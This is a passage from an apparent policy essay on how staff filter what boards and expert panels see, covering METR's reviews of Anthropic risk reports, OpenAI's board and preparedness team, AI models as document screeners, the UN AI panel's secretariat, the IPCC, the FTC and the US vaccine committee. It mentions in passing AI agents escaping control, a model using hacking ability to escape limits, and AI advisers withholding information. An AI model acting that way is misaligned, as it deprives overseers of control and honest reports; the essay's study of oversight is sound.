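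None of this shows that Anthropic's leaders were badly informed, since anyone who read the private report knew that the factor might exceed two. The staff who assembled the figures had included this caveat, but the company left it out of the published report. It is unclear who chose the public wording, and someone who believed the estimate was too high might have chosen it in good faith.

METR's other reviews put the redactions in context. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing more that was important to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic redact or veto the text,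 and Anthropic did neither. But the review relied only on the company's internal report. The absence of redactions may reflect this narrower access, since reviewers who see less confidential material are less likely to include something that needs redacting.

A summary can also be too weak to support its conclusion even when nobody removes anything from a review of it. METR (2026) judged this to be true of Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used AI. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's report gave only summaries of the survey and other internal evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but outsiders had not.

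### What OpenAI's directors were told

OpenAI's board oversees the people who filter the information it receives. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed one of them, the chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned to the job within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two incidents from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4, but Toner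 asked for the records and found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the panel had approved it. Nobody told the directors about this during a six-hour board meeting, and they found out when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway on the way out.

OpenAI rejected this account. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after Altman's return, said he was disappointed that Toner kept going back to the matter. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman "highly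 forthcoming". They added that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, which is a fair reason why nobody thought its launch needed the board's attention.

The two sides partly answer different questions. WilmerHale examined why the board acted and whether it had to. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, which does not settle whether the statements Toner described were accurate. A board can lose trust in a chief executive over what he told it about safety procedures without believing that any product is dangerous.

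If the former directors are right, the chief executive filtered the information that reached the board, and an employee with no formal role in the board's work got round him in a corridor conversation. Toner's request for the records worked better than general suspicion could have, because she was checking a specific claim against a document. But she had to know there was a claim worth checking, and nobody could have asked for the records of the test in India without first hearing that it had taken place.

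The evidence against Altman was selective too. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. Most of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had no seat on the board. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. The directors dismissed Altman without giving him a chance to reply, so they acted on a file prepared by people who wanted him gone. Murati had no vote but helped to bring about the dismissal, which the board reversed within the week.

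### Could AI models do the screening?

An AI model could read every test record, incident report and staff memo and choose what a committee should see. The hard part is judging which documents matter. Unlike a law clerk, the model would not tire, and it has no manager to please, although its developer's training could influence what it selects.

The closest available test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers rated each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs with a preferred proposal in each. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model they report, Claude Fable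 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A small error rate per judgement adds up when a document must pass through several layers. Suppose a warning reaches the committee only if it wins three separate comparisons with less important papers. A screener who is right 77% of the time lets it through in 46% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time in 22%. The conditions are invented, and a real screen would keep more than one document at each stage. But the human figure isn't reassuring either, and *TASTE* left out the pairs researchers were unsure about, which are the ones a committee most needs help with.

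The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may share a blind spot. It covers promising research, not warnings, and a model might be better at identifying an alarming test result than at ranking research plans. Checking a summary against its source is probably easier still. A model comparing the two versions of Anthropic's August report would only have to detect that one sentence in the private version was missing from the public one.

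Researchers have also begun to test whether AI advisers are honest when their goals differ from the user's. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses Crawford and Sobel's ranges as a benchmark. For each gap between the adviser's goals and the user's, the formula gives the largest number of distinct reports that a purely self-interested adviser could credibly make. A model that reliably conveys more than that is sharing more than self-interest would allow. If it conveys less, it may be withholding information, or it may be using a less informative way of reporting, which the theory also permits.

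Even a capable and honest model needs someone to tell it which files to read, how long the summary should be and what counts as important. At a laboratory, that person would probably belong to the evaluation team or report to the executives. If they ask only for unresolved objections, the model will leave out any that a manager closed the night before.

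## Drafting the text that an international panel adopts

An international panel usually adopts a whole report, so its members have to agree on hundreds of sentences. Because a panel of forty people cannot write those sentences together, somebody has to outline the report, draft it, collect comments and edit the result. A secretariat often does at least part of this work.

The outline determines how much room each subject gets. A subject with its own chapter gets authors, pages and probably a paragraph in the summary, but otherwise it may get a sentence in another chapter. Whoever recruits the contributors also affects what each chapter treats as well established, because experts know their own literature best.

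A first draft has much the same advantage as a proposal that is hard to amend. If each of 40 members objected to ten sentences and the panel discussed each objection for five minutes, the discussion would take about 33 hours, longer than a three-day meeting. Many sentences will therefore survive because nobody had time to argue about them. Members can send their other objections in writing, but the staff who collate them may either pass on twelve separate complaints or report only that some members wanted more caution.

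Drafters also choose how to describe disagreement. In an invented example, 30 of the 40 members think developers will be unable to control the next generation of AI agents reliably, eight are unsure, and two think developers will manage it. Each of these sentences is true:

- Most members expect developers to be unable to control the next generation of agents reliably.
- Members disagree about whether developers will be able to control the next generation of agents.
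- Nobody can guarantee that developers will be able to control the next generation of agents.

The two optimists may object to the first sentence, and many of the 30 will find the second too weak. All 40 can accept the third, because even optimists rarely offer guarantees. A drafter with a deadline will therefore be tempted to use it, but readers can't tell from it whether the panel was nearly unanimous or evenly split.

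Most readers see only the summary or the press release, so whoever writes those can again choose what to emphasise. Timing matters too, because a draft that arrives a week before the deadline leaves time for at most one round of comments.

### The UN panel and the dispute over its secretariat

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel must publish an annual report, based on existing research, on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may add shorter thematic briefs. It makes no policy recommendations and does not cover military AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed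 country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

UN staff helped to choose the panel's members. According to the United Nations, three of its bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, which left the General Assembly no alternatives. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two. The Inquirer quotes an American complaint about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen them.

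Governments had also argued about who should support the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They did not want UN officials to advise on the panel's working methods or the content of its reports, and they were unwilling to give ODET the secretariat. He explains that UN bodies compete for donors and mandates, and some advise governments on the rules in ways that serve their own interests.

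Oweke represented one side in these talks, but the successive drafts are consistent with his account. The table draws on an early United Nations paper (2025), CADE's summary of the first full draft (*Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*), the UN General Assembly's second revision (2025) and the final resolution.

| Text | Who would support the panel |
|---|---|
| February 2025 paper | a secretariat within the UN, in coordination with UN agencies |
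| March 2025 draft | staff from across the UN, including ODET, ITU and UNESCO |
| June 2025, second revision | staff from across the UN, with no office named |
| August 2025, final resolution | staff from across the UN, including its Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |

The three offices still became part of the secretariat. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that ODET and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate it, with members from ITU and UNESCO. ITU and UNESCO were expected to be involved because they jointly lead the working group that the resolution mentions, but ODET's involvement was unexpected if Oweke is right about what governments wanted. Governments had removed ODET's name without agreeing on another office to lead the secretariat, which left the choice to the Secretary-General.

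Governments also gave up a way of supervising the panel. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* summarises a May 2025 draft that proposed a "Plenary on AI", where governments would discuss the panel's work twice a year and give it their input. The June revision replaced this with a yearly discussion in the General Assembly, and the final text allows up to two a year. The resolution also contains no detailed rules of procedure, and Oweke writes that the panel's leaders have to devise their own.

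The EU's scientific panel has less freedom than the UN panel to set its own rules. Under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), it adopts its rules of procedure "on a proposal by and in agreement with the Secretariat". The Secretariat therefore writes the proposal and can veto any changes that members want to make. The resolution gives the UN panel's secretariat no such right.

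The UN calls the secretariat's role "enabling". It says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. But the role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which is more than the administrative help Oweke says governments had in mind. The members control this support only if they know what they are asking for and check what they get.

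### Who wrote the July 2026 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The last page lists 21 people in the secretariat. Gill and eight other ODET staff handled coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs came from five other UN bodies, but the list does not include their duties. Three people from the United Nations University provided "editing and drafting support".

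UN staff helped with the drafting under an unusual arrangement. The three drafters answer to the panel on content and language, and to their university on administrative matters. They must also follow the timetable of the secretariat, ODET, and share their drafts with it. If this works as described, ODET can see drafts and set deadlines but cannot tell the drafters what to write.

According to Bengio, the members kept control of the main choices. He told the General Assembly in June that all of them had helped develop the report's structure and that the panel as a whole had chosen the subjects of its seven working groups (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no extra say.

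A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions. It met weekly, and any member could attend. This role probably gave its volunteers more influence over the final wording than the secretariat or the average member. Bengio had a reason to present the process favorably, but he gave details in public that the other members could have contradicted.

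The schedule may still have given the drafting staff some influence. Ressa told reporters at a United Nations briefing that the panel wrote the report in about six weeks. The General Assembly had in effect set the deadline, because the panel had to present its work at a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Most members were already attending two or three meetings a week, so they had good reason to accept a drafter's wording if it was close enough to what they meant.

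One prominent idea is easier to trace. The report warns that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have good evidence about a risk, it may be too late to act. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, for this. The idea may have reached the text in several ways, but the citation points to a co-chair's earlier work rather than to anything specific to ODET.

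Ressa said that 40 scientists who must agree on the wording "build toward the center", and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report's executive summary says there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Members with very different estimates of the danger could all sign that sentence, which resembles the third sentence in the invented example.

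### Suspicion and evidence

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked why the report gave so much attention to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and so much less to the harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. They also objected that the report smoothed over disagreement, which the panel is tasked with documenting. The report states only that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point.

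They are concerned that the secretariat, ODET, has its own policy mandate, and they want a firewall between ODET and the scientific work. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

Bengio had already answered part of this at his June briefing, when he said that the panel chose its own subjects and picked those it thought most pressing and relevant to policy. He did not explain how members decided which subjects were most pressing, or what they did with minority views. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeated in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the secretariat does not direct the science. This assurance addresses the concern about ODET, but outsiders cannot check it.

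Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design it. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention whose objectives they serve. A drafter could easily make such a change while shortening a paragraph, but a panel member could equally have asked for it. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. The reported ties are a reason to look into the panel's funding, but they don't show what the secretariat's drafters did.

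Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions, but add that this is "not evidence of capture". Similarly, ODET's position gives it opportunities to influence the text, and its policy mandate may give it a motive, but evidence of influence would have to show a change in the text. For example, a record might show that a staff member weakened a finding in a working group's draft and that no member had asked for the change.

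The panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, provides a small part of the necessary record. According to its web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, earlier versions of the text will be listed alongside updates. This will let readers see only the changes made after publication.

Publicity may be a better place to look for staff influence. ODET staff are the press contacts for the September release, which states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The web page more cautiously calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to a loss of human control. The release also says that the brief does not predict severe loss of control, so it does not misrepresent the panel's conclusion. The more dramatic sentence could as easily have been a co-chair's choice as a press officer's.

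### A chair with the final word

The International AI Safety Report, a separate project that began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, gives its chair much more control. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair, again Bengio, had the final decision on its scope, writers and content, down to the wording.

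The secretariat took part in almost every step. It managed the recruitment of writers and advised the chair on whom to choose. It convened a panel of advisers nominated by governments, collated their comments and coordinated the edits. It also advised on making the text suitable for policymakers, which could affect what went into the summary. But the chair could overrule it at any of these steps.

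The chair and secretariat tried to reach consensus with the governments' advisers, and if that failed, the chair decided. Advisers who still disagreed with the near-final version could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. This right is useful because it lets readers see the disagreement without letting one government block the report.

The 2026 edition, published in February, kept much the same structure. Bengio chaired it, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The UK AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, so British officials helped to manage comments from other governments. This mattered less because the chair had the final word.

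### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control. Its 195 member governments approve the outline of each report after a scoping meeting of experts. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments selects them. The authors are responsible for the chapters.

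Each of the IPCC's three working groups also has a technical support unit, a small staff that organises authors' meetings, manages drafts and keeps track of comments. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and drew 78,007 review comments, about 333 per author. The authors must respond to every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses with the final report, so readers could see if a support unit had ignored an awkward objection.

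Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, so each side can keep out sentences the other wants. In 2014 the draft summary on cutting emissions included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments removed these figures, which were politically awkward for some countries, but they stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would see them.

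| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the outline | members | chair | governments |
| Who chooses the authors | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | chair, with advice from the secretariat | the elected bureau, from nominations |
| Who has the final word on the summary | members | chair | governments, within limits set by the authors |
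| What a dissenter can do | decline to endorse every point | for a government adviser, ask for a footnote or appendix | for a government, hold up approval |

Line-by-line approval restrains the support units as well as the authors, because 195 governments would have to approve any slanted sentence in the summary. But it is slow, and it gives a say to governments that may want weaker wording. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years, which would be far too long for AI. The UN panel avoids both problems by keeping governments away from the text, but it depends on its own members to notice what staff have changed.

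Governments can restrain staff by withdrawing funding as well as by controlling the summary. One co-chair's home country usually pays for a working group's support unit. In February 2025 the US government ended the contract for the unit supporting the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and kept its delegation away from an IPCC meeting in China. The unit's staff lost their jobs on the project, although there had been no dispute over anything they had written.

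### What researchers have found about international secretariats

Researchers have tried to measure what secretariats change by reconstructing how a text developed. They compare drafts and interview officials and diplomats, looking for a point where staff wanted something different from what governments wanted, acted on it, and got the text changed. This method, called process tracing, can show whether staff influenced governments or simply agreed with them, but it depends on finding out what each side wanted beforehand, which people may misremember once they know the result.

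Jörn Ege, Michael Bauer and Nora Wagner used process tracing in *How do international bureaucrats affect policy outputs?* (2021) to study the strategies staff use to gain influence. With Eva Thomann, they then compared 17 decisions in four international organisations in *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter in the making of global public policies?* (2023). They looked for combinations of conditions associated with staff influence, rather than estimating the average effect of each condition. This suits the subject because expertise might help staff only when governments have not already taken firm positions. But 17 decisions are few for such a comparison. Even four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, leaving about one decision per combination, so a single misjudged case could change the result.

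Research on environmental treaties shows more clearly when staff have little influence. In *Managers of Global Change* (2009), Frank Biermann, Bernd Siebenhüner and their co-authors compared nine international environmental bureaucracies through case studies. The secretariat of the UN climate convention had hardly any influence, and Per-Olof Busch's chapter on it describes staff in a "straitjacket". Governments had too much at stake to let officials take the initiative, and the officials learned not to try. The ozone secretariat was far smaller but had more influence, so having many expert staff does not guarantee influence.

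In *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014), Sikina Jinnah argues that secretariats are most likely to have influence when governments' preferences are still weak and nobody else could easily do the staff's work. Governments in the climate talks had strong preferences, which fits the null result. Katharina and Axel Michaelowa later found that the same secretariat's influence was growing in one part of its work, a scheme for crediting projects that cut emissions in developing countries. The scheme required a steady flow of technical decisions, which its part-time board relied on staff to prepare.

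Some studies that find no staff influence may also underestimate it. Joanna Depledge, who studied the relationship between chairs and staff in the climate negotiations, notes that the secretariat's contributions often appear under the chair's name. Delegates may accept a compromise from a chair that they would reject from officials. A researcher who counts only proposals bearing the secretariat's name would then find no influence, even if staff wrote the compromise.

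Jinnah's two conditions suggest that ODET's influence on the UN panel is likely to be greatest over the timetable, the handling of comments and the presentation of reports to governments. Oweke observes that most members are unfamiliar with UN politics and procedure. They therefore have fewer firm views on these matters and nobody else to turn to. Staff would find it harder to change a scientific finding that members care about, because the members know more about AI than the secretariat does and many have firm views on it.

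## How far outcomes follow staff, and how far staff follow their superiors

Board members with firm views can overrule their staff, but they may never need to, because staff who know those views can write a paper that reflects them. When a board agrees with its staff, it is therefore hard to tell from outside which one followed the other.

The table compares three invented boards that each adopt 95 of the 100 recommendations they receive in a year. The last column counts the decisions that would have gone differently if the board members had done all the work themselves.

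| Board | Staff and members want the same | They want different things | What happens when they differ | Decisions staff changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 90 | 10 | staff recommend their own view; members accept 5 | 5 |
| Deferential | 40 | 60 | staff recommend their own view; members accept 55 | 55 |
| Anticipated | 40 | 60 | staff recommend what members want 55 times and their own view 5 times; members reject those 5 | 0 |

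All three boards adopted 95% of their staff's recommendations, but staff influence differed. Staff changed more than half the decisions at the board that defers to them, and none at the board whose staff recommend what they expect it to want. A real board may defer to staff on cybersecurity, where its members know little, while on launch dates its staff recommend what they expect it to want.

Staff sometimes have good reason to anticipate what their board will accept. A proposal with no chance of passing wastes time, and officials who serve an elected government are supposed to carry out its wishes. The habit is more worrying in an evaluation team, whose job includes telling board members things they would rather not hear.

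### Telling the three boards apart

One approach is to look only at known disagreements, where staff put their view on record before they learned what the members wanted. The like-minded board accepts the staff's view in 5 of its 10 disagreements, and the deferential board does so in 55 of its 60. At the anticipated board, an observer would find five disagreements, all of which staff lost, and could not see the other 55. Staff also choose when to object. If they spoke up only when they expected to win, their success rate would be high even if they usually gave way. The nuclear commissioners' refusal to require filtered vents is useful evidence because staff argued openly for filters and lost, but staff who expected to lose might not have written that recommendation.

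A change of people gives a better test.

| Board | New members with different views, same staff | New staff with different views, same members |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | same recommendations, more rejections | new recommendations, more rejections |
| Deferential | same recommendations, same decisions | new recommendations, new decisions |
| Anticipated | new recommendations, new decisions | little change |

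The law-clerk study that compared summer petitions with others relied on a change of staff, since new clerks arrive each July while the justices stay. Changes that affect only the staff are rare. A new government or chief executive often replaces members and staff together, and usually arrives because circumstances have changed.

Comparing drafts with final texts can also help, as in studies of international secretariats, but a draft adopted unchanged is hard to interpret. Members may have deferred to it, or staff may have removed everything objectionable before anyone else saw it. Notes that staff wrote before first speaking to their superiors would reveal more, but few organisations keep them.

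### Niskanen's all-or-nothing agency

The economist William Niskanen made the best-known case for staff dominance in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, an agency seeks the largest budget it can get. Gill (1995) explains in *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* that the agency has two advantages over the legislature that funds it: it knows how much the legislature values its work, and it can offer a whole programme at a single price without listing the cost of each part.

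Suppose a legislature pays for safety inspections. The first inspection each year is worth about $100,000 to it, and each further one is worth $1,000 less than the one before. Every inspection costs $60,000. The legislature would do best to buy about 40, which are worth $3.2 million and cost $2.4 million, a gain of $800,000. But the agency offers only a choice between 80 inspections for $4.8 million and none. Since 80 inspections are worth about $4.8 million, the legislature loses nothing by accepting, but it no longer gains the $800,000, and the agency gets twice the budget it should have.

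Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendent has less power than this, because voters who reject his budget often keep something better than nothing. Gill describes a 1983 model by Gary Miller and Terry Moe that weakens the agency further by requiring it to state its cost per unit. In the example, the legislature would learn that an inspection costs $60,000 and order 40. The agency could still exaggerate the cost, but in a later model by Jonathan Bendor, Serge Taylor and Roland Van Gaalen, the legislature can check and punish it, so an agency head who dislikes risk exaggerates less. John Conybeare added that an agency has less power if a competitor can do the same work, and more if the work needs specialists or equipment that nobody else has.

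This theoretical work identifies what an agency needs to dominate its overseers, but it can't establish how many agencies have it.

### The Federal Trade Commission and its overseers

In the 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, seemed to be dominated by its staff. The FTC tried to restrict advertising aimed at children, sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers, and investigated undertakers and opticians. In 1979 senators attacked it in public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted several of its projects.

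Barry Weingast and Mark Moran thought the FTC had been doing what its overseers in Congress wanted until those overseers changed. They set out the argument and main results in a 1982 article, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, and published the full study as *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983). Congress seldom held hearings about agencies and approved their budgets and appointments with little scrutiny, which some people took as evidence that agencies ran themselves. Weingast and Moran replied that a Congress in full control would behave the same way. An agency obeys if it knows that disobedience will cost it money or bring a hostile investigation, so Congress rarely has to investigate.

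To separate the two explanations, they looked at the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC. They measured its members' views using the 0-to-100 scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gave each senator. These scores alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters.

They then compared the subcommittee's scores with the FTC's choice of cases between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer law that protects borrowers. It brought a smaller share under older laws on wool and fur labels and under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. The FTC corresponds to the staff of the invented boards and the subcommittee to their members, so here the staff's choices moved with the members' views.

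After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from 14 members to six, only two of whom had served on it before, and it soon became much less friendly to consumer activism.

| Average score | 1977 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Senate | 46 | 38 |
| Subcommittee | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee's chairman | 50 | 32 |

On this account, the FTC remained under Congress's influence. It had started many cases to please the old subcommittee and could not drop them as quickly as the new one wanted. Weingast and Moran note that as late as 1977 Congress was still criticizing the FTC for making rules too slowly.

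The subcommittee's turnover would have been an excellent test of how new members affect outcomes when the staff stay the same, but the estimates stop in 1976, just before it happened. Weingast and Moran could only use them to predict a sharp fall in Truth in Lending cases. Timothy Muris's *Rules Without Reason*, an article from the same period, gives some idea of what came next. The FTC began 16 major rulemakings within 15 months of a 1975 law that confirmed its powers, three more by the end of 1978, and only one important one after that. The near halt fits Weingast and Moran's theory, but the initial rush seems to have ended in 1976, before the subcommittee changed, perhaps because the FTC's staff already had more work than they could handle.

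The statistics have other weaknesses. They cover only thirteen years, and both senators and the FTC may have been responding to the public's enthusiasm for consumer protection. The FTC also couldn't bring Truth in Lending cases until that law took effect in 1969, so some of the change may reflect new legislation rather than quiet pressure from a subcommittee. Moe, Miller's co-author, objected in 1987 that the theory neglected the president, who nominates the commissioners and chooses the chair, and the agency's own leaders and staff. Muris also questioned the argument, in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), and Weingast and Moran replied. Even so, *Bureaucratic Structure and Congressional Control*, by William Shughart, Robert Tollison and Brian Goff, accepts that the make-up of oversight committees influences what agencies do.

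Niskanen could also be partly right even if Weingast and Moran are right, because his model is about the size of an agency's budget and their data are about its mix of cases. An agency might bring the kind of cases its overseers like and still get too much money for bringing them.

Michael Pertschuk became the FTC's chairman in 1977. He had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, the subcommittee's parent, and had written much of the legislation that the FTC enforced. So although the FTC's staff may have followed the senators, the senators had relied on a non-voting adviser of their own to write the laws.

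Weingast and Moran worried that the FTC followed a few senators who did not represent the rest of Congress. An AI company's evaluators may likewise be very responsive to the executives they work for but much less responsive to the board of directors.

### Appointment and override at OpenAI

OpenAI's executives have direct versions of the controls that Weingast and Moran attributed to Congress. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, leadership decides whether to reappoint the Safety Advisory Group's members when their one-year terms end and what resources the work gets. It also chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the Group needs and so settles disagreements within it. The role of chair "is expected to rotate", but the framework sets no fixed term.

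OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without waiting for the Group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse those decisions. A board committee can also demand reports, but leadership supplies them, so the directors partly depend on the people they are checking for information.

A member who objects to several launches might reasonably fear that she won't be reappointed to the Group the next year. At the Federal Reserve, members who voted against a decision had less influence afterwards, even though they did not face reappointment by the chair every year. But the same rules could make the Group more influential. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior loses less by relying on an adviser who shares her goals, and a chief executive is more likely to listen to people he chose himself. There is also a good case for letting somebody decide when the Group is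 late or divided, because otherwise a few advisers could stop a launch by never finishing their review.

If outsiders learned that leadership had accepted 95% of the Group's recommendations, they couldn't tell which of these effects explained the rate. They are unlikely to learn the rate, because the framework does not require the company to publish advice that leadership rejected. Employees can find out more, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the Group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive material, and compare it with what the company did.

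### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Group depends on evaluators, and OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to the newspaper's report, as summarised in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams and put different people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

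"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said the day after Constantin's article appeared. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added the denial to the article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

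The two sides mostly agree about who does the work, but they disagree about whether several specialists under one head of safety are still a team. Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view, whereas OpenAI says Jain is in a position to have one. The disagreement matters most for dangers that span specialties, such as a model that uses its hacking ability to escape the limits on its other abilities. A cyber specialist and a self-improvement specialist might each expect the other to report such a danger.

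This appears to be a change of staff under the same superiors, so it should help show how far outcomes depend on staff. The evaluators' warning about Astra's hacking ability came within weeks of the reported reorganisation. According to Axios, the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Whatever happened to the team, its members or successors could still get executives to act on a warning, even when that meant delaying the company's work.

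The reorganisation may still have made a difference. After the Hugging Face breach, executives may have welcomed a cautious finding that they would otherwise have resisted. Much of the testing may also have begun under the old arrangement. And a strong result in cybersecurity is the kind of finding a specialist would make, so we can learn little from it about risks that fall between two specialists' fields.

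### The US vaccine committee, 2025–26

In the United States, a superior changed both the membership of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) and the role of its staff. ACIP is an expert committee that recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's director decides whether to adopt its advice, and that decision affects insurance coverage. ACIP also determines which vaccines the government buys for children under the Vaccines for Children programme.

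IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes ACIP's usual process. Working groups review the evidence and develop proposals, then the committee goes through a standard framework in public and votes. The framework covers benefits, harms, cost, fairness and whether people will accept the vaccine. CDC staff traditionally did much of the work behind these reviews.

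In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He appointed replacements in stages, and the first small group met later that month. CDC staff still presented evidence on several subjects at that meeting, but Lyn Redwood spoke on thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury that a few flu vaccines use. Redwood was a former leader of a group critical of vaccines that Kennedy had once chaired. The agency had posted a paper by CDC staff that found no link between thimerosal and autism before the meeting, and then took it down. The members voted to recommend only flu vaccines without thimerosal.

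In August the government also removed medical societies' representatives from the working groups. At a meeting in December, speakers from outside the CDC's regular vaccine staff presented much of the case for changing the advice on hepatitis B.

The committee had particular trouble with the wording of its votes in September 2025. Members first voted 8–3, with one abstention, to stop recommending a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox for children under four, who could still have separate injections. They then voted on whether the Vaccines for Children programme should follow the new advice. Most voted "no", which meant that the programme would keep paying for the combined vaccine. Some said they were unsure what they were voting on. The next day the committee voted again and reversed the result. In December the committee postponed its hepatitis B vote by a day after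 members complained that the question kept changing.

The overnight reversal is unusually good evidence that wording and explanation can change a vote, because the members and the medical evidence were the same on both days. It is weaker evidence about the effect of missing staff, because CDC employees were still at the meeting and may have helped write the confusing question. Most of the members were also new, and an experienced committee might have noticed the problem at once.

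### What the courts stopped

On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, issued a memo that reduced the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children, from 17 to 11 according to ABC News (2026). Superiors could therefore bypass the new committee as well as the old staff.

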